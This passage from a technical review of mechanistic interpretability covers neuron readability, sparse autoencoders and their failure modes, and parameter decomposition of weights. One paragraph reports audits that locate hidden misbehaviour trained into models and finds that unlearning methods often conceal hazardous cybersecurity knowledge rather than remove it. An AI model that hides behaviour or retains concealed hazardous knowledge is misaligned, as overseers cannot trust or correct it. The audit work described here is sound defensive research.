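Splitting a model into experts may also make its neurons look more selective than they otherwise would. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, which narrows what they can respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends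 much less on the token itself.

The average loss can also hide large errors on a few tokens. If every token normally has the same loss, a rise of 2.9% could mean that the loss rose slightly everywhere, or that it doubled on about one token in 34 and stayed the same on the rest. The affected tokens might be the ones a safety researcher cares about. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls that an original aim of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that were absent from a model's training. Results on ordinary text are weak evidence about such situations. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods would work on models with secret architectures, though testingthewaters expects at least some of them to transfer. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with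 up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, which eases doubts about size but not about unusual inputs.

### Modes and descriptions

People can't reliably judge by eye whether two texts are related, so Tigges and colleagues look at what a neuron does with them. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used its output. They then group these small circuits into what they call modes. Two texts that look different can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they found few modes even in those.

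This replaces a judgement about meaning with a measurement, but someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as the same mode. A looser threshold gives fewer modes.

The tests of descriptions depend less on such choices. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on a neuron and write a short description of it. Another model then used the description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado's ski resorts and the description just mentions Colorado. Random passages hardly ever mention Colorado, so the description would do well despite being too broad. Passages about Denver's airport would be a better test.

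In a more demanding test, a model had to use the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the main model's predictions, and then put the predicted activations in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable. A description that only gets the topic right gains little on this test, because the predicted activations go back into the running model. But the test covers only strong activations. The researchers also used descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is impressive evidence that the descriptions capture something that drives these neurons, though other things may drive them too.

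### What a neuron writes

A neuron may activate on very different inputs, but it can only add a multiple of its vector w to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, therefore judge neurons mainly by w. They interpret w with the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

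The neuron for "John" shows why this helps. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w, which makes "John" more likely. An existing automatic description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, doesn't mention the name. A fixed vector could still stand for two unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap rarely found this.

Researchers also gave up on neurons because some earlier work suggested that representations change from layer to layer, so the same vector might mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, researchers can compare neurons from different layers directly.

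The remaining objection was that a model seems to spread each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still read how the model recalls it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Without labelled examples, they used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones. A team that already has good labels should probably still train a classifier. Neurons are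 more attractive when labels are scarce or when nobody knows what to look for.

In an audit, researchers don't know in advance what to look for. Shone and Dunlap took models that researchers had trained to misbehave and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, before fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. These results are some of the more convincing evidence that neurons are useful, because they don't depend on how many functions each neuron has.

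### Starting with neurons, and when to stop

Arora and colleagues recommend trying neurons thoroughly before turning to learned features, and they want anyone who proposes a new kind of dictionary to compare it with neurons. This is sensible, because neurons need no extra training and a failed attempt wastes little effort. A researcher could start by ranking neurons by their influence on the behaviour in question, then look for a small group that preserves the behaviour when the other neurons in the same layers are turned off. It is worth describing the neurons, by what activates them and by what they write, only after finding such a group. The descriptions can then be tested on examples chosen to be difficult.

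Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* how well reading neurons directly can work. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million pieces of text, without choosing behaviours in advance, and recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups. They tested each group on new text by switching it off to see whether the prediction depended on it. They also tested keeping the group on and switching off the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are important almost everywhere.

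One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of each change by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move away from the original. Switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". Keeping only these six and four of the generally important neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The six neurons largely duplicate each other, so removing any one of them does almost no damage, and a researcher who tested neurons one at a time could easily conclude that none mattered.

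The method found thousands of groups, for tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "there", closing parentheses and adding numbers, but they cover a limited part of what the model does. With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Some of the rest may be due to the search missing groups that exist. These figures are far below Cammarata's 90%, but the results are compatible. Most neurons could have a clear function even if most predictions depend on too many of them, in combinations that rarely recur.

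The clearest sign that neurons are the wrong unit for a question is that no small group of them is enough to preserve the behaviour being studied. A long list of neurons won't explain much, however good their labels are. Another sign is that removing weak activations eliminates the behaviour, even though the model's average loss hardly changes. Descriptions based on strong activations would then leave out activations that the behaviour depends on.

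Even when individual neurons are clear, labeling them one by one can be a clumsy way to describe what they do together. Feucht and colleagues (2026), cited by Shilov and colleagues, found 28 neurons in one layer of the same Llama model that carry out addition, including in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups that follow repeating cycles of different lengths, much as the last digit of a number repeats every ten. Describing the cycles is shorter than writing 28 separate labels, and it explains why the same neurons are used for hours and months. The curve for character counts in the line-break study had the same advantage over its ten features.

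Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with a baseline of random directions in the same activation space, and anyone who repeats their kind of analysis should do the same. If random directions have as few modes as neurons do, the low count comes from the method of analysis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand than neurons did. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the later architectural changes that Cammarata credits with making neurons readable, so current models may behave differently.

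A single mixed unit is not a good reason to give up on reading the rest, and *DUNE* (2026) describes a way to split one. The method groups the examples that activate the unit by which of its inputs contributed to the activation, then divides the unit's incoming weights into subunits, one for each group. The subunits add up to the original unit. The method was designed for image models, but *DUNE* also tries it on language models, where it splits the entries of an MLP layer's output instead of the neurons before W₂.

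Examining neurons will not reveal computation that happens outside the MLP layers. Shilov and colleagues found seven neurons that the model needs to repeat a file name from earlier in the text, but attention moves information between positions, and they have not tested how the neurons and the attention heads work together. The residual stream, which connects the MLP and attention layers, has no neurons of its own, so reading it requires first finding suitable directions in it.

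## Learning features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can train a probe to find a direction in the residual stream, but only for a property they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find directions without a list of properties. If superposition is right and only a few of a layer's many features are active at a time, each activation should be close to a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which the SAE might learn from example activations.

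Two teams applied this method to language models in 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used it on a tiny transformer at Anthropic. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, arrived at it independently. The steps are:

1. Run the network on a large amount of text and record the activation h at one place in it. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations.
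2. Encode each activation as a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Uh + b).
3. Decode the list into an approximation of the activation, ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and each entry of z is the amount of that direction to add.
4. Adjust U, b, D and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of D at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to match. Many papers call the entries of z "features", but others use the neutral word "latents" because it is an open question whether the entries match the network's own features.

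The penalty is essential because infinitely many combinations of the 4,096 directions can give the same 512-number activation, and sparsity is the only reason to prefer one of them. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is extremely hard computationally, and the SAE's encoder only approximates it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder partly because it resembles an ordinary MLP layer, whereas a more powerful search might find features that the network itself cannot access.

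The researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary and the value of λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. For the same 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with from 512 to 131,072 latents, and nothing in the method shows which size is correct.

### What the first dictionaries found

Bricken and colleagues examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. One team member scored latents and neurons on a 14-point rubric without knowing which were which. The samples ran from weak to strong activations, because neurons often seem to respond to a single thing if one looks only at their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median score for a latent, taken over separate ranges of activation strength, was 12. The team considered anything above 8 quite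 interpretable.

Some latents had no counterpart among the neurons. One responded to Hebrew text, for example, but no neuron had Hebrew among its top examples. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's output, the model kept 79% of the improvement that the layer makes to its predictions.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly released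 a version called Golden Gate Claude, as agarriga recalls in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. Another latent responds to errors in computer code. Turning it up made the model invent an error message for correct code, and turning it down made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the bug.

These results explain much of the enthusiasm that followed. Templeton and colleagues also found latents more interpretable than neurons, but both comparisons predate the 2026 studies that found neurons in current models largely interpretable.

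Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how often it appeared in text. Capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents. The researchers thought that finding every feature this way would take far more computing power than training the model had. More efficient methods could reduce the computing power needed, so the incompleteness is at least partly an engineering problem.

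### Dead latents and weak readings

Many latents in a large dictionary are dead, meaning that they never activate. In Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were inactive on all of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. This is a failure of optimisation, because a latent that never activates gets no training signal that could revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues (2025, reviewed by Shi and colleagues) instead trained dead latents to reproduce what the other latents missed. Together with a better starting point for the encoder, this kept the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Without such measures, the share could reach 90%.

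A second problem, shrinkage, comes from the penalty. Suppose that an activation contains exactly one dictionary direction, with strength a. The SAE has to choose z to minimise (a − z)² + λz, and the best choice is z = a − λ/2. The reading is therefore too low even when the direction is exactly right, and a direction weaker than λ/2 disappears altogether. Several variants avoid this or give better control over how many latents are active:

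| Variant | What changes | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated | One calculation decides whether a latent is active and another how strongly; only the first carries a penalty | About half as many active latents for the same accuracy at many sites |
| TopK | The encoder keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero | The researcher sets the number of active latents directly |
| BatchTopK | The limit applies to the average over a batch of tokens | Complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones |
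| JumpReLU | Each latent learns its own threshold, and the penalty counts active latents | It underlies Gemma Scope, an open collection of over 400 dictionaries |

Gated SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than the original design, but in a blind comparison, people found the latents of the two designs about equally interpretable.

### When the penalty favours the wrong dictionary

Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet became two in the medium-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that mainly respond to the word "the", each in a different context. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would reveal an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise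 this set in less detail.

Splitting can also happen when the data has no finer features. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two features. Over a wide range of λ, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary with two. Narrower latents in a larger dictionary therefore do not by themselves show that the network makes the same distinctions.

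In feature absorption, a latent for a general property fails to activate on some inputs that have the property. Suppose that a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular unit directions w₁ and w₂. The word "short" then produces the activation w₁ + w₂, and any other S word produces w₁. One possible dictionary has a latent for each direction. Another replaces the second direction with one halfway between w₁ and w₂. This new latent alone can reproduce the activation for "short", with a strength of √2. If the general latent has encoder weights w₁ − w₂, its strength is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

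Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. For 100 S words, ten of which are "short", the penalties (before multiplying by λ) are:

| Dictionary | 90 other words | 10 uses of "short" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate latents | 90 × 1 | 10 × 2 | 110 |
| Absorbing latents | 90 × 1 | 10 × 1.41 | 104.1 |

The absorbing dictionary scores better on the training objective, even though someone reading the top examples of the general latent would confidently label it "starts with S". Counting active latents instead of adding up their strengths makes the difference larger, 110 against 100. Better optimisation can't fix this, because the optimiser already finds the solution that the objective rewards. Superposition isn't the cause either, since the two directions are perpendicular.

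Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in the language model Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. Switching off the specific latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%. The researchers measured only first-letter spelling, and the rates depend on thresholds they set by hand. But a latent for deception could plausibly fail to activate on some cases of deception in the same way, and a list of its strongest activations would not reveal this.

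Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by training nested groups of latents. The smallest group must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes it must do the same, and so on. If the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not, the smallest group's squared error on the word "short" is 2 when the "starts with S" latent is inactive and 1 when it is active, so training favors activating it. In Gemma 2 2B, this design reduced the measured absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, but it explained two percentage points less of the variance in activations.

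SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries and found that widening a dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka. Very narrow dictionaries instead merge features that tend to occur together. Matryoshka training measurably reduces absorption, but researchers impose its hierarchy, and the network may not organise its features that way.

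### Whether two runs give the same dictionary

An SAE starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can produce different latents. If a latent is a real part of the network, it should presumably appear in both runs. To check, researchers train a second SAE and look for latents whose directions closely match those in the first. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match, and found matches for 94% of the latents.

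The latents that do not reappear from one run to the next seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. Although the unstable latents changed individually between runs, as a group they occupied much the same low-dimensional part of activation space. One would expect this if the data determine a subspace, such as a plane, but the axes within it vary randomly between runs.

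More data helps with stability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE needs less data to perform well than to recover the same latents reliably. A team that stops collecting activations once the reconstruction is good may therefore stop too early. The experimental setup can also make an SAE look stable. The archetypal SAE's reported stability came from giving every run the same starting point, and Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found no advantage when the starting points were independent.

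Even a latent that reappears in every run might not be a basic unit. Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own latents for each, which suggests that many of the original latents combine simpler concepts. The researchers tested only the dictionary, so it is unclear whether the network itself treats these concepts as separate.

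### Curved features and the unexplained remainder

Each SAE latent represents one direction, but some features seem to need more than one. Engels and colleagues (2025) found days of the week and months arranged in circles, each in a two-dimensional part of activation space. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only this part of a layer's activations from one run to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. The circle of months may instead be twelve related one-dimensional features squeezed into a small space. An SAE can reconstruct the activations fairly well in either case, so good reconstruction doesn't show which explanation is right.

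In practice, a curved feature appears as a family of latents that each cover a narrow, overlapping range, like the ten latents for character count in the line-break study. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that they used far more latents for each curved feature than its dimensions required. Most dictionaries had separate latents for a year's decade and its last digit. Grouping latents that are often active together recovered colours, days and temperatures, even where grouping by similar directions failed. Such grouping makes the curve easier to find after training, but the SAE still cannot represent it as a single feature.

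Even a good dictionary leaves part of each activation unexplained. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was missing. In another study, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured the missing share for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and fitted the formula

missing share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

This gives about 31% with 16,000 latents, about 22% with a million and, by extrapolation, 19% with a billion. A different method might do better, but making the same kind of dictionary larger looks like a slow way to remove the error. Larger dictionaries also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that they have trouble with particular kinds of content.

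When Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE latents in a small model, they found that removing the part of the residual stream that the SAEs left unexplained severely disrupted the model. They therefore had to keep that part in their circuits as a component that nobody could interpret.

### Tests against simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be the best tool for a job, so researchers have compared SAEs with methods that need less compute. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect known concepts in four conditions where ready-made features ought to help: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE latents worked better on some datasets, but ordinary logistic regression did better on average in every condition. Such comparisons depend on the choice of baseline. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026),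 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note that part of the apparent advantage of some SAE classifiers disappears when the competing method can also combine information from several tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), tests both detection and steering with 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For steering, an AI judge rates whether the output contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the benchmark combines these ratings into a score from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, a small fine-tuning method 0.543, a steering vector made by subtracting average activations 0.239, and SAE latents 0.165. Supervised methods also detected concepts better than SAE latents did.

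Some of the gap came from choosing the wrong latents. AxBench chose them by their automatic labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose them using labelled examples instead, SAE steering came close to a standard fine-tuning method, though prompting remained better. The dictionary therefore contains some useful directions, but finding them this way requires labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. A simpler method also did better in a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Steering with average differences in the raw activations scored 84.5, while steering with average differences in SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole difference.

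Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025. That December, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks, partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. He recommends first trying prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and using more complicated methods only if these fail.

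This is good advice when someone can name a concept and give examples of it. But such tests give the competing methods labeled examples, which an SAE is trained without. In a small comparison with only a few examples per concept, Templeton and colleagues couldn't interpret the directions they got by subtracting activations, and most of these directions failed to steer the model as expected, even where latents had worked.

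### Where dictionaries still help

SAEs seem most useful when a person needs a list of possibilities to inspect. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and concluded that a reusable set of latents can help with exploration even when other methods better predict a known target.

An experiment called SHIFT, by Marks and colleagues, shows how a readable list of latents can help. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, so it learned to rely on gender. They then found the 67 latents in the small model Pythia 70M that most affected the classifier's answers, and a person switched off the 55 that looked irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for the group it classified worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 random latents changed nothing. In Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised the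 worst group's accuracy from 18.2% to only 50.0%, but retraining the classifier afterwards brought it to 92.9%, almost as high as with training on balanced data.

The person using SHIFT needed no examples that separated gender from profession, but had to know that gender was the problem. On Pythia, a method that built a new classifier from hand-picked keywords did worse than SHIFT, but on Gemma it did better than SHIFT without retraining. The result is therefore good evidence that people can use latents to edit a classifier, but weaker evidence that latents are the best units for doing so.

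Latents may also be better for finding a concept than for changing it. Cassano and colleagues (2026) studied image generators in which researchers had tried to erase concepts by pushing latents to negative values. Between 43% and 61% of the images had visible flaws, compared with 1–2% from the unmodified generators. When one method was changed to use the latents only to locate the concept, and then replace those parts of the activation, the share of flawed images fell from 57% to 16.3%.

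Outside language and images, latents can be checked against measurements of the real world. In models of single cells, many latents matched entries in biological databases, but when researchers disturbed 48 proteins that regulate genes, only 3 produced the specific response expected. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) trained an SAE with 22,528 latents on Walrus, a model that simulates fluids and other materials. Some patterns of latents recurred across simulations, but they did not match the standard ways physicists break down such flows. The model may use unfamiliar physical concepts, or the dictionary may have divided familiar ones in an unhelpful way, and the latents alone can't show which explanation is right.

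### What the objective leaves out

An SAE is trained to summarize activations sparsely, which doesn't directly reward finding the units that the network computes with. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is only a proxy for what they want. The research agenda *Sparsify* gives only an empirical reason for expecting sparsity to lead to short, meaningful descriptions: "the justification is simply that it appears to work".

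An SAE can reconstruct much of its input while missing almost all of the underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) showed this with artificial data, mixing 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and training SAEs with 3,200 latents on the result. Two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in a similar test, so the task was possible. With a real network, nobody has a list of correct directions to check against.

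Searching more thoroughly for a good combination of latents doesn't necessarily help. On another artificial benchmark, encoders that did this reconstructed their inputs accurately but were poor at finding the true features, because they exploited accidental overlaps between directions. Board games offer a partial check on real networks. In a model trained on chess moves, the best SAEs scored 0.48 on a test of whether single latents identify facts about the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. The information was accessible in the model, but the SAEs often divided it up differently.

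One response is to change what the SAE is trained to preserve. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a direction that varied a great deal but barely affected the model's output after the first token. They designed end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's predictions when their reconstruction replaces the original activation. A version that also had to match later activations used only two latents for that direction. But preserving the output alone isn't enough to identify the right units. An SAE trained only to do that found different latents in each run, and its reconstructions led the model to the same answers through different internal computations.

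Transcoders take another approach. They read the input of an MLP layer and learn to predict its output through a sparse list of latents, so they imitate a computation instead of summarising a single activation. This makes it easier to see how latents in different layers are connected. If latent i in one layer has strength zᵢ and writes along dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer reads along uⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j is

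zᵢ × (dᵢ · uⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the input, so researchers can calculate the other factor once from the transcoder's weights. With ordinary SAEs, the path between latents runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, so both factors change with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) found that transcoders were at least as accurate as SAEs in three small models, whereas the Gemma Scope team found them less accurate in all six layers it compared. The results may differ because each team tuned its own method more carefully. The formula describes connections in the transcoder, which exist in the original network only to the extent that the two compute their outputs in the same way.

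## Decomposing the weights and training more readable networks

SAEs and transcoders both learn from activations, whose structure comes from both the network's computation and the data passing through it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such methods are likely to find "features of the activations" rather than the features of the model that researchers want. Suppose that a network represents colour and shape along separate directions, and its later layers read them separately. If nearly everything red in the data is also round, a sparse dictionary can use one active latent instead of two by learning a latent for "red and round". That latent describes the data well, but no later layer uses the combination. One of the post's authors agreed in the comments that this is "not a knockdown argument". End-to-end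 SAEs, for instance, already take later layers into account.

Researchers have responded by changing what they study. Some decompose the network's weights, which stay the same whatever the data. Others train a new network whose weights are easier to read.

### Splitting up a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

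Each term is called a subcomponent. Given an input x, the first subcomponent computes v₁·x, which measures how far x extends along v₁, and adds u₁ times that number to the output. There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method looks for one in which each input needs only a few subcomponents. This relies on the assumption that different tasks, such as predicting the weather and translating Ancient Greek, mostly use different parts of the weights.

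*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* applies this to the toy network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Two subcomponents are enough to make up the matrix that compresses the input, but almost every input would need both. If there are five instead, one for each feature, an input with only feature 1 needs only the first subcomponent, because the other four output zero.

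In the matrix that recovers the features, the subcomponents read from overlapping directions. So when feature 1 is active, the subcomponent for its neighbour, feature 2, produces 0.309, which the bias cancels. Without that subcomponent, the value before the ReLU is −0.309, and the output for feature 2 is still 0. One subcomponent is again enough, even though the features are in superposition.

Subcomponents can also combine to perform a more complicated operation. The same post gives the example of a network that stores the time as an angle on a 24-hour clock and adds three hours by rotating it 45 degrees. Two subcomponents that are always active together can reproduce this rotation exactly, whereas a transcoder would need a separate latent for each time of day.

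### Finding out which parts an input needs

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), came out in 2025. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, keeping each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible for each input. Apollo Research tested it on toy networks with known mechanisms and recovered most of the mechanisms, but only after a lot of tuning, and some components still mixed mechanisms together. Each component also had as many parameters as the whole network, so storing a thousand of them would take a thousand times the memory.

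Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these huge components with the subcomponents described above. Their method, SPD, also trains small auxiliary networks to predict how important each subcomponent is for each input, from g = 0 (removable) to g = 1 (essential). During training it multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent stays fully on, while a removable one can end up anywhere between off and on. Training then pushes the masked network to give the same outputs as the original and pushes the values of g down.

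Random masks rule out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have one component for every training example, each of which reproduces the network's output on that example alone, plus a remainder that makes the parts add up to the network's weights. It would pass a test that switches off everything except the component for the current example. It would fail under random masks, because the components for all the other examples would be partly on as well and would make the output wrong.

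SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all of its toy networks, including two on which APD had worked poorly. But one of these was the 50-neuron model, which probably doesn't compute 100 functions after all, so recovering the expected mechanisms there is weaker evidence for SPD than it seems.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) tried SPD on the language model GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. The paper warns that when a decomposition covers so little of the model, training can add new computation to the unused components. Researchers would then be interpreting computation that the original model doesn't perform.

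### VPD and a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and decomposed the remaining 28 million weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes two main changes to SPD.

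First, VPD adds a search for the worst masks, using an optimiser that adjusts r to damage the output as much as possible. Random masks test typical combinations of removals and can easily miss the harmful ones. When the researchers trained without this search, the optimiser could find masks that made the network do worse than random guessing.

Second, VPD penalises subcomponents that many inputs need. Suppose that one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs, each needed on four tokens in a batch and never on the same token. Splitting it in two leaves the total number of times that tokens need a subcomponent at eight. VPD therefore adds a penalty of s log₂(1 + s) for each subcomponent needed s times, so the split lowers the total penalty from 25.4 to 18.6. VPD introduced this penalty because some subcomponents did one job when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly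 negative, like the two poles of a neuron.

VPD used about 10,000 of its 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token. Many have an obvious role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". To compare the subcomponents with transcoder latents, the researchers asked an AI judge to find the one passage in a set that did not activate a given unit. The judge did about as well with VPD subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

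Feature splitting seems to be much less of a problem for VPD than for activation dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), whereas transcoders used nearly all the latents available to them.

VPD also works on attention layers, where SAEs and transcoders have had trouble. Many models have an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, VPD traced the behaviour to one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, both spread over several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. Studying the heads one at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

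The decomposition only approximates the original model, which has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on, but 2.94 with only those that VPD marks as important. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. On the MLP layers, VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives, although VPD still performed better on tests that differed from its training.

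As a practical test, the researchers edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its write direction so that the model would complete the emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers call the example cherry-picked. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports better results from fine-tuning just the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Both results are encouraging signs that subcomponents correspond to something real in the model, but the tests were very small.

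### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers to be more readable by keeping most of their weights at zero. When a neuron has only a few connections, training is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

The models are similar to GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers keep the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with a dense network and gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also limit activations, so that about a quarter are nonzero at each point where the network reads or writes.

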